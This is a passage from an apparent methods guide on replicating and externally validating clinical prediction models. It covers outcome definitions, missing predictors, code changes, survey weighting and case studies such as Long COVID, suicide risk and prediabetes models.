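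Sometimes a team has good reason to change the outcome definition. Several COVID-19 models predicted admission to intensive care or death, but hospitals differ in which patients they send to intensive care, and in a crisis they may ventilate patients on other wards. Gupta and colleagues therefore defined the outcome as death or breathing support beyond standard oxygen, wherever the patient was. This makes hospitals easier to compare, but it tests the models on a slightly different outcome from the one they were built to predict.

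Definitions can also change within a single project, as happened with the N3C Long COVID model that the All of Us team had moved to its own platform. N3C first trained the model on patients who had visited a specialist Long COVID clinic at least once. Once doctors had a diagnosis code for Long COVID, U09.9, one such code was also enough. For the second version, Crosskey and colleagues required at least two U09.9 codes or two clinic visits. A single code can be a mistake, or can mean that a doctor considered Long COVID and then ruled it out.

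A patient with one code and no clinic visits therefore counts as a case for the first version but not for the second. The stricter rule should reduce false cases, but it probably also favours people who are more ill or see doctors more often. These people may be easier for the model to identify because it uses the number of visits as a predictor. The second version had a C-statistic of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the version the All of Us team used. But the two figures refer to different definitions of Long COVID, so the difference doesn't show how much the model improved.

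The index date changed as well. The first version collected data around a patient's first recorded infection, leaving out the 45 days on either side. The second divides every patient's records into overlapping 100-day periods and gives a probability for each. It excludes data from 7 days before to 28 days after any known infection, to avoid classifying the infection itself as Long COVID. Because the periods don't depend on an infection date, patients don't need a recorded infection to be included. A team that ran the second version on a cohort built for the first would leave out many of the people it was redesigned to find.

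### Patients with missing data

Excluding patients with missing data is also an entry rule, although papers often describe it as data cleaning. Yan and colleagues removed records that were less than 80% complete. Before fitting the final tree, they dropped another 24 of the 375 patients because they lacked at least one of the three markers.

At the London hospital, requiring an LDH result would have removed more than half of the patients. The remaining patients would not be a random sample, because doctors decide whom to test. Doctors may not test someone who seems well, and a patient who dies soon after arrival may never be tested. Excluding untested patients can therefore remove both the mildest and the most severe cases, which could raise or lower the C-statistic.

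Gupta and colleagues filled in missing values with multiple imputation, which estimates each value several times from the patient's other data. This works best when those other data explain why the value is missing. El-Solh and colleagues doubted that they do for blood tests, since doctors order them for reasons the records may not show. They filled the gaps with average values instead, which keeps every patient but makes the untested ones look more alike than they are.

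A replicator can first apply the original paper's exclusions, so that the results are comparable, and then repeat the test on everyone for whom a doctor might want a prediction. If the two results differ a lot, the published performance may apply only to patients with complete records.

### Telling an artefact from a real difference

Even a carefully rebuilt cohort will differ from the original. *Lessons learned in replicating data-driven experiments in multiple medical systems* (2013) describes a search for possible causes of heart failure in the records of two medical systems with different patient populations. It gives three possible explanations for results that disagree between two places: an artefact of how care works, a real difference between the populations, or a failure of the method. These are hard to tell apart because two medical systems usually differ in both their patients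 and their record-keeping.

Plotting the outcome and each predictor by month can help distinguish a change in the population from a change in how the data were measured or recorded. A population usually changes gradually, while a new code, form or machine can change the records suddenly, which will often show as a jump in the plot. Van Maurik and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that changes its analyser for a thyroid hormone. The normal range was 7–16 pmol/L on the old machine and 11–21 on the new one, so patients' results would rise although their thyroids had not changed. Individual patients' records don't show such a switch, so van Maurik and colleagues recommend involving a clinician or nurse who knows the local system.

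Comparing several kinds of data also helps show whether the new patients are sicker. If they are, they should have more abnormal blood tests, longer stays and more deaths, as well as more diagnosis codes. If only the codes differ, the hospital may just code more thoroughly. A difference that disappears when both cohorts use the same code list probably came from different definitions.

A team can check a method for failures by running it on data for which the right answer is known. Crosskey and colleagues applied the second Long COVID model to the same group's records from 2018 and 2019, before the disease existed. At their chosen cut-off, the model flagged 7.5% of patients, all of them false alarms. It flagged 17.9% in the pandemic records. They subtracted the first figure from the second to get a rough estimate that 10.4% of the group had Long COVID. This assumes that false alarms were equally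 common in both periods, which is uncertain because the pandemic also changed how often people saw doctors.

### Checks before running the model

The team should check the cohort before looking at any predictions, so that it can correct mistakes without knowing whether a correction makes the model look better or worse.

The first thing to compare is the number of patients left after each entry rule. The counts below are invented for the heart failure example.

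| Step | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions for heart failure | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removed: died in hospital | 350 | 340 |
| Removed: transferred to another hospital | 250 | 30 |
| Removed: further admissions of the same patient | 400 | 0 |
| Final cohort | 4,000 | 4,630 |
| Returned within 30 days | 800 (20%) | 1,158 (25%) |

The final cohorts differ by only 16%, but the new team forgot to limit its cohort to one admission per patient. This could explain much of the higher return rate, because people with repeated admissions are especially likely to return. The number of transfers is also suspiciously small, and the new hospital may record most of them in a different field.

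The totals can match even when the cohort is wrong, because two mistakes can cancel out. Van Maurik and colleagues suggest asking a clinician to list patients who ought to be in the cohort and checking that the software has found them. The team should also read the records of a random sample of the included patients, since the clinician's list won't reveal people who don't belong in the cohort.

The next step is to compare the cohorts' characteristics in a table, including how common the outcome is and how often each predictor is missing. For the three-marker COVID-19 model, researchers would have seen a warning sign in even a short table. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the patients.

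| | Wuhan, used to build the model | London, at admission | Model's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 46% | 28% | – |
| Median LDH, U/L | 269 (196–593) | 395 (309–511) | 365 |
| Median CRP, mg/L | 26 (2–98) | 97 (45–179) | 41.2 |

On arrival, more than three-quarters of the London patients with a CRP result were above the model's CRP cut-off, and more than half of those with an LDH result were above its LDH cut-off. Only 28% of the cohort died, so the cut-offs were unlikely to separate the patients who would die from those who would survive. The LDH figure is less reliable because doctors may have chosen sicker patients for the test, whereas nearly everyone had a CRP result. The Wuhan LDH values are also more spread out than the London ones, as expected if they came from a mixture of dying and recovered patients.

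The team should check the timing of every predictor. For a blood test, they should find out when staff took the sample and when the result became available, since a doctor can't use a result that is still in the laboratory. Diagnosis codes need particular care, because a hospital may assign them after discharge but date them to the start of the stay. The team should also compare the time from admission to each measurement in patients with and without the outcome. If the measurements come systematically later in one group, the researchers may have used the outcome to choose them.

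## Matching the predictors when the new data lack some of them

Even a correctly rebuilt cohort may lack some of the model's predictors. Held, Kessels and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Handling Missing Variables in Risk Prediction Models*, describe uncollected predictors as the main obstacle to external validation. For example, *Predicting COPD 1-year mortality using prognostic predictors routinely measured in primary care* reports that primary care records contained enough information to calculate only three of nine published scores for the risk of death in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

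### How predictors fail to match

A predictor is "systematically missing" when the new data don't contain it for anybody. A hospital may never have recorded smoking, for example, or a trial may have banned a drug whose use is one of the predictors.

A predictor that seems to be missing may also be recorded under different codes. Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, found 26 diagnosis codes for urinary tract infection used at two Utah health systems. Ten appeared only at the first system, five only at the second, and 11 at both. Someone who used the first system's code list at the second would miss every infection recorded under the five codes that appeared only at the second.

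Sometimes the new data include a predictor with the same name that was measured differently. ACCEPT, a model that predicts flare-ups of COPD, uses a 50-item symptom questionnaire. Busy clinics rarely have time for it, and those that measure symptoms at all may use a simpler questionnaire with a different scale.

Finally, because doctors are less likely to test patients who seem well, a missing result can itself carry information about risk.

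### What each remedy tests

Suppose a logistic model gives smoking a weight of 0.7 and the new data don't include smoking. A smoker with a linear predictor of −1.0 has a risk of 27%, while an otherwise identical non-smoker has a linear predictor of −1.7 and a risk of 15%.

If the team sets smoking to zero for everyone, both patients get 15%. If the team knows that 25% of such patients smoke, it can enter 0.25 for everyone instead. This adds 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 to −1.7, and both patients get 18%, which matches the average true risk in a group with 25% smokers. If the team used zeros, the model would appear to underestimate risk, with an O:E ratio of about 1.19, even if its published weights were perfect.

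Neither remedy distinguishes smokers from non-smokers, and both give the same C-statistic because they rank patients in the same order. A decision tree that separates smokers (1) from non-smokers (0), however, would usually send a patient with the average value of 0.25 down the non-smokers' branch, so entering the average would have the same effect as entering zero.

The team can do better if it has other information related to smoking. Suppose the model doesn't include chronic bronchitis, and 60% of patients with it smoke, compared with 15% of those without it. These shares give a risk of 22% for a patient with bronchitis and 17% for one without. The table shows what the team would test with each remedy.

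| Remedy | Smoker's risk | Non-smoker's risk | What the team is testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, smoking recorded | 27% | 15% | The published model |
| Set smoking to zero | 15% | 15% | The published model, used as if nobody smoked |
| Enter the average | 18% | 18% | The published model without its information on smoking |
| Estimate smoking from other variables | 22% with bronchitis, 17% without | 22% with bronchitis, 17% without | The published model combined with a second model that guesses who smokes |
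| Use a proxy, such as a prescription for nicotine patches | 27% with a prescription, 15% without | 15% | A model of treated smoking, with a weight meant for all smoking |
| Use a smaller published version | Same for both | Same for both | The smaller model |
| Refit without smoking | Same for both | Same for both | A new model, so this is no longer an external validation |

*ACCEPT 2·0* (Safari, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) tested an updated version of the ACCEPT model on 1,091 patients from the placebo group of TORCH, a trial of inhaled COPD drugs. One of the model's predictors is whether a patient uses a long-acting muscarinic antagonist, an inhaled drug whose use serves as a sign of more severe disease. TORCH did not allow participants to take it. Safari and colleagues argue that entering zero for this predictor would be wrong, because a patient who was forbidden the drug might still have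 needed it.

They instead used four other datasets to model how likely a patient with given characteristics was to use the drug. For each TORCH patient, they randomly assigned drug use with that probability, calculated the risk, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Calibration was similar when they set drug use to zero for everyone, so the choice of remedy mattered little in this case, though they had to try both to find that out.

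ACCEPT itself also uses statins, which lower cholesterol, as a proxy for the risk of heart disease. A replicator would have to consider whether local doctors prescribe statins to the same kinds of patients. If they don't, the model's weight for statins would be wrong even if the prescription records were perfect.

Held and colleagues tested six methods of handling a predictor that is missing from entire cohorts. They used data on 7,892 COPD patients from nine cohorts in the United States, Europe and Latin America, including age, breathlessness, airflow obstruction and whether the patient died within three years. They deleted breathlessness from whole cohorts, applied each method, and compared the results with those from the full data. Every method of filling in the values was better than the common practice of leaving the cohort out. The best was multiple imputation that allowed for differences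 between cohorts. However, this requires other cohorts that recorded the predictor, and a team with a single hospital's data may not have any.

Which remedy looks best also depends on how it is judged. *Simulation study* (Bonnett, Marson and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of replacing a predictor that had no recorded values. In its preliminary results, repeatedly drawing values at random did best, with re-estimated weights that differed from the originals by only 0.02 on average. But random draws contain no information about the individual patient, so they cannot help a model rank people. The simulation also ignored relationships between predictors, which make better guesses possible.

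The remedy should suit the way doctors will use the model. If they will always know whether a patient smokes, the missing data are a problem only for the test, which should estimate how the model would perform with complete data. Multiple imputation is a reasonable way to do this. If doctors will sometimes not know, the test should fill in missing values by the same rule as the clinic's software. That rule has to work for one patient at a time and cannot use the outcome, which researchers often include when they impute values in old data. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2024) consider deterministic imputation, in which a fixed rule always produces the same value for the same patient, better suited to risk prediction than multiple imputation.

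Riley and colleagues call the handling of missing data in external validation an unresolved topic. They advise first testing the developers' strategy for missing values, if the developers specified one. Most did not, so a replicator may need to try several plausible options. *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review, found that 42 of 78 validation studies did not explicitly mention missing data.

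A replicator can also ask the original team to delete the missing predictor from its own data and test the model again. Suppose the published C-statistic is 0.80, the original team gets 0.77 without smoking, and the replicator gets 0.76. Then 0.03 of the 0.04 gap comes from the missing predictor and only 0.01 from the new patients. Without the extra test, the replicator might attribute the whole gap to the new hospital.

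### When a gap carries information

Developers sometimes add a missing indicator, a predictor that equals 1 if a patient has no result for a test and 0 otherwise. *Developing and validating the CE-MACE model*, from 2026, does this for two measures of COPD severity in a model that predicts heart attacks and similar events after a COPD flare-up. A replicator who filled in missing values for those two measures would be testing a different model, even if the estimates were good.

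Using a missing test result as a predictor relies on doctors everywhere having similar reasons for ordering the test. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of methods, warns that models built this way may not transfer to places with different measurement habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors at one hospital test lactate only when they fear an infection is becoming dangerous, and the model subtracts 0.8 from the linear predictor of anyone without a result. A patient there who looks well isn't tested and has a linear predictor of −2.0, which gives a predicted risk of 12%. At a hospital that tests everyone, the same patient has a normal result, which adds nothing to the linear predictor, and the model no longer subtracts 0.8. The linear predictor rises to −1.2 and the predicted risk to 23%, although the patient is no sicker.

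The right way to handle missing values can differ between predictors in the same model. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* sets out three methods. If a patient has no recorded diagnosis of a condition such as diabetes, the researchers will assume that she doesn't have it. For blood tests and similar measurements, they will use missing indicators, because a doctor's decision to order a test may be related to the patient's health. They will use multiple imputation for predictors that should always be available to doctors using the model. A replicator should look up the method for each predictor. If a predictor is missing much more often in one cohort than in the other, a missing value may not mean the same thing in both.

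### Suicide risk models after a change of codes

US health care switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10) in October 2015, so models that used diagnosis codes had to work with a new set. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (2021) tested four models built on records from 2009 to mid-2015 at seven US health systems. After each outpatient visit, the models estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or a death by suicide within 90 days. Separate models cover visits to mental health specialists and visits to other doctors, mostly in primary care, at which the doctor recorded a mental health or substance use diagnosis.

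The researchers applied the published weights to visits between 2014 and 2017 at the same seven systems. The table gives the C-statistics.

| Outcome and type of visit | Original test | Later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, mental health specialist | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Suicide attempt, general medical | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Suicide death, mental health specialist | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Suicide death, general medical | 0.833 | 0.804 |

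For suicide attempts, every visit in the new test took place after the switch to ICD-10. The models ranked patients slightly better than before, even though the recorded diagnoses had changed a lot. Among specialist visits, the share of patients with an anxiety disorder recorded in the previous five years rose from 62% to 80%, and the share with a personality disorder rose from 6% to 16%. Predicted risks were mostly close to observed risks, but were too high for the patients at greatest risk. Among specialist visits above the original cut-off for the top 0.5%, the average predicted risk of an attempt was 17.4%, while the observed risk was 12.0%.

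The models of suicide death got worse, but the new codes probably weren't the cause. Some of the visits in that test took place before the codes changed, and every code-based predictor in these models was also in the suicide attempt models. The researchers suggest that the death models were more overfitted from the start because deaths are much rarer than attempts. The new data included only 356 deaths, and the smaller decline in performance, for general medical visits, could be due to chance.

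Another possible cause is the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that includes a question about suicidal thoughts. About a third of the predictors in the death models came from the PHQ-9, and the share of visits with an answer to that question more than doubled between the two periods. When few patients fill in a questionnaire, a doctor's request for it may be a sign of concern, but the request is a much weaker sign once the questionnaire becomes routine.

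The health systems had also changed some research definitions, such as which clinics counted as mental health specialists. To test whether this mattered, the researchers extracted the 2009–2015 visits again under the new definitions and reran the models. The C-statistics were almost identical to the published ones, so the new definitions could not explain the fall. Replicators with access to the original institution's data could run the same check.

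The result suggests that models built on broad categories such as "depressive disorder" can still work after a change of codes if someone assigns the new codes to the right categories. It is less informative about a move to another hospital, because the systems were the same and so were some of the patients. The predictors also covered the previous five years, so even patients seen in 2017 had several years of history in the old codes.

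### Grouping codes to move infection models between hospitals

Kiser and colleagues tested whether broader categories also help a model work at another institution. They trained models to detect four kinds of infection after surgery, so that hospitals could monitor infection rates without nurses reading every record. They used 70% of 5,775 operations at University of Utah Health for training, and tested the models on the rest and on 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare, which uses different record software. Trained reviewers at both places had identified the true infections by the same rules.

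One set of models used individual diagnosis codes, laboratory tests and drug names. Of the 9,559 such predictors in the Utah training data, 45% did not exist in the Intermountain data. The other set used 805 broader groups, formed by merging these predictors according to standard vocabularies that arrange codes in a hierarchy. For example, all the urinary tract infection codes became one predictor. Every group existed in both datasets. The table gives the C-statistics.

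| Infection | Individual codes, Utah | Individual codes, Intermountain | Grouped codes, Utah | Grouped codes, Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site infection | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping the codes reduced the fall in performance for all four infections. For sepsis, however, the grouped model's performance fell less only because it started lower, and at Intermountain it was slightly worse than that of the model with individual codes. The large improvement for pneumonia is uncertain because Utah had only 44 cases in total.

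Kiser and colleagues also tried using only the individual codes that both places recorded. For pneumonia, this achieved most of the benefit of grouping, so the main problem there had probably been codes that Intermountain never used. It achieved only about half the benefit for surgical site infections, and it made the fall in performance larger for urinary tract infections. Unlike grouping, it also requires knowing in advance where the model will be used.

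The models used data from the 30 days after surgery, including diagnoses and drugs recorded once an infection was obvious, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would predict infections in advance. The experiment also compared newly trained models, whereas a replicator who receives a finished model with weights for thousands of individual codes cannot merge those codes without refitting it. The practical option is to map each local code to the original one. *ArcMAP*, an April 2026 paper on British health records, describes this as cumbersome work that traditionally requires clinical experts to review every concept. Common data models reduce the work where hospitals have adopted them, but many have not. *First steps in establishing surveillance of bloodstream infections* surveyed European countries' plans for monitoring these infections and found that 15 countries stored most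 of their records in a nationally developed format, while only two reported using OMOP, a common data model.

### Blood pressure in intensive care

Having every predictor doesn't guarantee that a model will work. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, built a model to estimate intensive care patients' average blood pressure from other data, such as heart rate, temperature and blood tests. They used 7,167 patients from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and tested the model on 1,060 patients from eICU, which combines data from many US hospitals. Because the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no, they measured performance with R²:

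R² = 1 − (sum of (actual − predicted)²) / (sum of (actual − average)²)

An R² of 1 means the model's predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the test patients' average outcome for every patient. A negative R² means the model's total squared error is larger than it would be if the average were predicted for everyone.

For systolic blood pressure, the model with 22 predictors had an R² of 0.248 in Boston and −0.024 in eICU. Six of the predictors were missing from eICU, so Azam and Singh filled them in with Boston medians. More elaborate methods gave an R² of −0.004 and −0.016, so the choice of method made little difference. The researchers then trained a model on only the 16 predictors found in both databases. Its R² was 0.214 in Boston and −0.115 in eICU.

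A model can have a negative R² even when its predictors are useful. Suppose three patients have blood pressures of 110, 120 and 130, and a model predicts 130, 140 and 150. The model ranks the patients correctly, but every prediction is 20 too high, so R² is 1 − 1,200/200 = −5. Subtracting 20 from each prediction would raise R² to 1.

Azam and Singh tried a similar correction on their predictions and reached only 0.024, which they take as evidence of a fundamental barrier between institutions. However, they describe fitting the correction on Boston patients, so it could not remove an error specific to the eICU hospitals. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a simple local adjustment would have helped.

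The two eICU results are also hard to compare. The 16-predictor model had a smaller typical error than the 22-predictor model (17.3 mmHg compared with 18.7) but a worse R². This is impossible if both models were evaluated on the same patients, because the denominator of R² would be the same. The study therefore can't show that dropping the six predictors did any harm.

The main finding is still a useful warning, because the model did not transfer even though it used only measurements found in almost every intensive care database, such as heart rate, sodium and temperature. Azam and Singh suggest that differences in patients and measurement practices were responsible. The largest difference they found between the databases was in how often staff took measurements. But this is one small study of a model that performed poorly even in Boston, and its 1,060 test patients were only those with complete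 data, out of 5,000 extracted. It doesn't show how often models with fully matched predictors fail.

### Whether smaller models travel better

A model with fewer predictors is easier to test. If each predictor independently had a 95% chance of being available in a new database, all the predictors would be available 77% of the time for a model with five, but only 8% of the time for a model with 50. The evidence is mixed on whether smaller models also predict better in new places.

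Safari and colleagues produced versions of ACCEPT that left out the COPD drugs, the symptom questionnaire, or both. In TORCH, these versions predicted the main outcome, at least two moderate flare-ups or one severe one within a year, at least as well as the full model, with C-statistics of 0.759 to 0.762 compared with 0.756. For severe flare-ups alone, removing the questionnaire lowered the C-statistic from 0.764 to 0.744, although this could be chance. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the full model, because the researchers had to guess one of the drug predictors for every patient. Still, a clinic without the questionnaire would lose little by using a version that doesn't need it.

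The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* (Xu, Coleman and colleagues, 2022), which tested 67 models in three Chinese cohorts of people whose blood sugar was already raised. Models without laboratory tests had C-statistics between 0.50 and 0.64, and those with laboratory tests between 0.52 and 0.78. The best model in all three cohorts used three different measures of blood sugar. Someone who chose a model without laboratory tests because the new data lacked them would therefore have had little chance of a good result.

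But the models with laboratory tests did not necessarily have more predictors. They had between 3 and 17, and the others had between 4 and 17. The difference came from what the predictors measured. The suicide models are similarly ambiguous. The models of suicide death had 43 and 29 predictors and lost performance, while the models of suicide attempts had 94 and 102 and did not. But the death models were also trained on far fewer outcomes and relied more on a questionnaire whose use was changing.

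The number of predictors is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work at a new hospital. It is better to check whether each important predictor is closely related to the outcome and whether staff at the new hospital measure it in the same way and for the same reasons. Age and a standard blood test that every patient gets easily meet both conditions. A count of clinic visits or a questionnaire that only some doctors use may be just as informative at the original hospital, but it is much more likely to mean something different at the new one.

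## Moving a model between health records and surveys

Researchers who can't get another hospital's records may be able to use a survey instead. NHANES, a US survey that interviews and examines a representative sample, has data that anyone can download and includes people who rarely see a doctor. But surveys and health records differ in whom they include and how they record disease, and both differences affect how well a model appears to work.

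### Who is included and how diseases are recorded

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Hospital doctors often order it because they suspect diabetes, while staff on the NHANES survey measure it whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A model trained on hospital patients therefore learns only from people whom doctors chose to test. Untested people with the same age, weight and cholesterol may have a lower risk of diabetes, because the doctor may have ordered the test for a reason that isn't in the data, such as constant thirst.

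The two kinds of data can also disagree about the same person. *All of Us*, the US volunteer programme, collects both health records and questionnaires, and *Comparing medical history data derived from electronic health records and survey answers* (2022) measured how well they match. Positive agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, was highest for cancer, at 0.45. It was 0.21 for hearing and vision problems and 0.12 for infectious diseases. On the usual definition, a score of 0.45 means that if 100 people reported a cancer and 100 had one in their records, 45 would be on both lists. Neither source is reliably correct, because people forget or misunderstand diagnoses and records miss conditions that nobody coded. US patients' records are also scattered across health systems, as *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* points out.

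Health records and surveys differ even on basic facts such as race. *Comparing EHR-recorded Race/Ethnicity to Self-reported Race/Ethnicity* found that the recorded race differed from the participant's own answer for 12% of 217,546 people in All of Us, and more often for those who weren't White. Such comparisons are also limited to people with both kinds of data, who aren't typical participants. In *Epidemiology of atrial fibrillation in the All of Us Research Program*, only 12% of 173,099 eligible participants had both a medical history survey and health records. They were slightly older than the rest and more likely to be female and White.

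A "yes" for a diagnosis can also mean different things in health records and surveys. *Sociodemographic, health-related, and clinical characteristics and their associations with mortality* (Wang, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) compared 249,121 All of Us participants with NHANES participants from 1999 to 2018. It took diagnoses from record codes in All of Us and from the question "has a doctor ever told you" in NHANES. After adjustment for age, sex and race, people with a cancer diagnosis died at 2.79 times the rate of others in All of Us, but at 1.24 times the rate in NHANES.

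Wang and colleagues suspect that many people with a coded diagnosis were receiving treatment at the medical centres that recruited them, whereas a survey participant may be reporting a cancer cured 20 years ago. The length of follow-up probably matters too. Median follow-up was 2.8 years in All of Us and 9.4 years in NHANES, and a recent cancer is most dangerous in the first years. Either way, a model that learned its weight for cancer from record codes would probably overestimate the risk of death for survey participants who report having had cancer.

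Outcome data may also be less complete in health records. Among people aged 80 and over, Wang and colleagues found 17.5 deaths per 1,000 person-years in All of Us and 93.0 in NHANES, which gets its deaths from a national index of death certificates. All of Us volunteers may be healthier than average, but a fivefold difference suggests that the health records missed many deaths.

### Survey weights

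Survey organisers often recruit more people from small groups than their share of the population, so that they have enough of them to study. To correct for this, they give each participant a weight, which is roughly the number of people in the population whom that participant represents. The share of the population with a condition is then:

weighted share = sum of the weights of participants with the condition / sum of all weights

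Suppose a survey has 100 participants, 50 of them from a group that makes up only 20% of the population. In that group, 20 participants have prediabetes, compared with 10 of the other 50. The unweighted prevalence of prediabetes is 30%. Matching the population requires a weight of 0.4 for each member of that group and 1.6 for everyone else. The weighted prevalence is (20 × 0.4 + 10 × 1.6)/100 = 24%.

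Researchers can weight a model's performance in the same way. For the C-statistic, each pair of participants counts in proportion to the product of their two weights:

weighted C = sum of weight products for correctly ranked pairs / sum of weight products for all pairs

Tied pairs count half, as before.

An unweighted result describes how the model performed in the people who took part, and a weighted result estimates how it would perform in the whole population. A hospital may want neither, since its patients are older and sicker than the population. It could instead calculate new weights that make the survey participants resemble its patients. Weighting makes the result less precise, because the few people with very large weights have a lot of influence on it. Weights also can't represent people whom the survey excludes, such as nursing home residents in NHANES.

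### A prediabetes model in three populations

In 2018, Brian Wells and colleagues published a model that uses routine hospital data to find patients with an HbA1c of at least 5.7%, the threshold for prediabetes. They built it with data from 22,635 patients at a medical centre in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, 26% of whom had an HbA1c that high. The outcome has no upper limit, so it also includes undiagnosed diabetes.

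To get a short list of predictors, Wells and colleagues first fitted a logistic model with all the candidates, then looked for a simpler formula that could reproduce its linear predictor. They removed predictors one at a time as long as the rest explained at least 95% of the variation in the full model's predictions. Eight remained: age, body mass index, random glucose (blood sugar measured regardless of when the patient last ate), race, two measures of cholesterol, kidney function and smoking. The C-statistic in cross-validation was 0.765.

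Alhassan, Budgen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Current Glycated Hemoglobin Levels in Adults From Electronic Health Records*, tried to replicate the model with data from National Guard hospitals in Saudi Arabia. These data didn't include smoking, and nearly all the patients were of the same race. The researchers dropped both predictors and refitted the model, estimating new weights for the rest. They report an "accuracy" of 73.7% to 74.7% for three versions of the model, compared with 77% for the original. Their results table shows that these figures are C-statistics of 0.737 to 0.747, not the share of patients classified correctly. The table also contains an error, because each of the three estimates lies below its own 95% confidence interval.

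Casacchia and colleagues, including Wells, ran the NHANES test described earlier, applying the published weights unchanged to participants from 2017 to early 2020. The C-statistic was 0.787, up from the 0.763 they estimated for the original patients.

| | North Carolina records | Saudi records | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22,635 | 36,378 | 2,348 |
| Reason for the HbA1c test | A doctor ordered it | A doctor ordered it | Part of the survey |
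| HbA1c of 5.7% or more | 26.0% | 60.6% | 30.1% (22.5% weighted) |
| Glucose measure | Random | Random | Fasting |
| Average glucose in people with raised HbA1c, mg/dL | 96 | 149 | 110 |
| Predictors | 8 | 5 or 6 | 8 |
| Weights | Original | Re-estimated | Original |
| C-statistic | 0.763 | 0.737 to 0.747 | 0.787 |

The Saudi hospitals had the same kind of data as the original centre, yet their patients look the least like the original ones. Alhassan and colleagues removed everyone with a diagnosis code for diabetes, but the average glucose of 149 among patients with raised HbA1c suggests that many of them had uncoded diabetes. The team also excluded patients with missing values, and all the exclusions together reduced the data from 262,559 records to 36,378. Requiring complete tests may have selected sicker patients, which would also help explain why 60.6% had a raised HbA1c.

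Some predictors even had opposite relationships with HbA1c in the two cohorts. In North Carolina, average cholesterol was slightly higher in patients with raised HbA1c than in the others (192 mg/dL compared with 186). In Saudi Arabia it was lower (161 compared with 177), perhaps because more of these patients took cholesterol-lowering drugs. The original weights might therefore have ranked some Saudi patients in the wrong order.

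Alhassan and colleagues conclude that using the published calculator directly may be inappropriate in other populations. This is plausible, but they never applied the calculator. Their main evidence is that the predictors ranked differently in importance, with BMI second in North Carolina and last in one of the Saudi models. But the rankings also differed between their own three models, which used the same patients. Kidney function, for example, ranked fifth, sixth and third. They considered a full validation impossible without smoking data, but smoking was the least important predictor in the original model, so they could have run an approximate test by making a reasonable assumption about who smoked.

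### What the NHANES result shows

Casacchia and colleagues also built a larger model on the North Carolina records, using the LASSO, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. This model kept 23 predictors and had a C-statistic of 0.760, no better than the eight-predictor model. They couldn't test it in NHANES because the survey lacked some of the predictors.

The rise in the C-statistic is encouraging, but the survey may have been an easier test. The original model used random glucose because the hospital's records didn't reliably show whether a patient had fasted before a glucose test. In NHANES, the researchers used fasting glucose, which doesn't depend on recent meals. It probably reflects long-term blood sugar more closely than random glucose does, which would help the model rank people better.

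Glucose was higher in the survey even though fasting values should, if anything, be lower, so the change of measure can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that NHANES included more people with undiagnosed diabetes. Among people with raised HbA1c, glucose also varied much more in the survey than in the hospital cohort. People with very high glucose are easy to identify, so having more of them would also raise the C-statistic. Casacchia and colleagues could check this by removing everyone in the diabetic range from both cohorts and comparing the C-statistics again.

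They excluded survey participants who said a doctor had told them they had prediabetes or diabetes, and anyone taking medication for either condition. This suits a model meant to find people who don't know they have a problem. It probably made the test harder, because many of the excluded people would have been easy to identify. But excluding people by self-report differs from excluding them by diagnosis codes. The survey sample still includes people who have forgotten a diagnosis, while the health-record sample still includes people diagnosed at another hospital.

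The intercept of 0.102 in NHANES means that predictions were too low on average, by roughly 1.5 percentage points, which contradicts the "overestimation" that Casacchia and colleagues describe. The slope of 1.097 doesn't fit their description either, since a slope above 1 means that high predicted risks are too low. If the intercept and slope came from a single fit, people with a predicted risk of 60% would have an actual risk of about 63%, and people with a predicted risk of 5% would have one of about 4%. The model would then have overestimated risk only for people at low risk, and only slightly. The slope's confidence interval, 0.993 to 1.209, also includes 1.

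The integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.020, or 2 percentage points. With survey weights, the index fell to 0.013 and the intercept to 0.033. Among participants with raised HbA1c, weighting lowered the share who were Black from 35% to 18% and raised the share who were White from 31% to 58%. The C-statistic stayed at 0.787, so the model's ranking didn't depend much on the survey's mix of participants.

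Casacchia and colleagues suggest instead that the effect was small because they had divided every weight by the average weight. But dividing all the weights by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so it can't affect a weighted average. The weights did make the results less precise, widening the interval for the slope to 0.944–1.274.

After the team recalibrated the model to the unweighted NHANES data, its calibration index was 0.004. But they calculated the index in the same participants they had used for recalibration, which guarantees an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

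### Long COVID in records and in patients' own reports

In both health records and surveys, a blood test identifies who has prediabetes. Long COVID has no such test, so health records rely on a doctor's diagnosis and surveys rely on the symptoms patients report.

Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*, compared health records and surveys in RECOVER, the US research programme on Long COVID. Its adult participants fill in symptom questionnaires every three months. Researchers turn the answers into a score based on 11 symptoms, such as fatigue, brain fog and palpitations, with more points for the symptoms most closely linked to an earlier infection. People who score 11 or more count as "highly symptomatic". Participants could also use an app to share their health records, and 1,501 of 14,172 (11%) did. They were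 older than the rest and more likely to be White and to have a degree.

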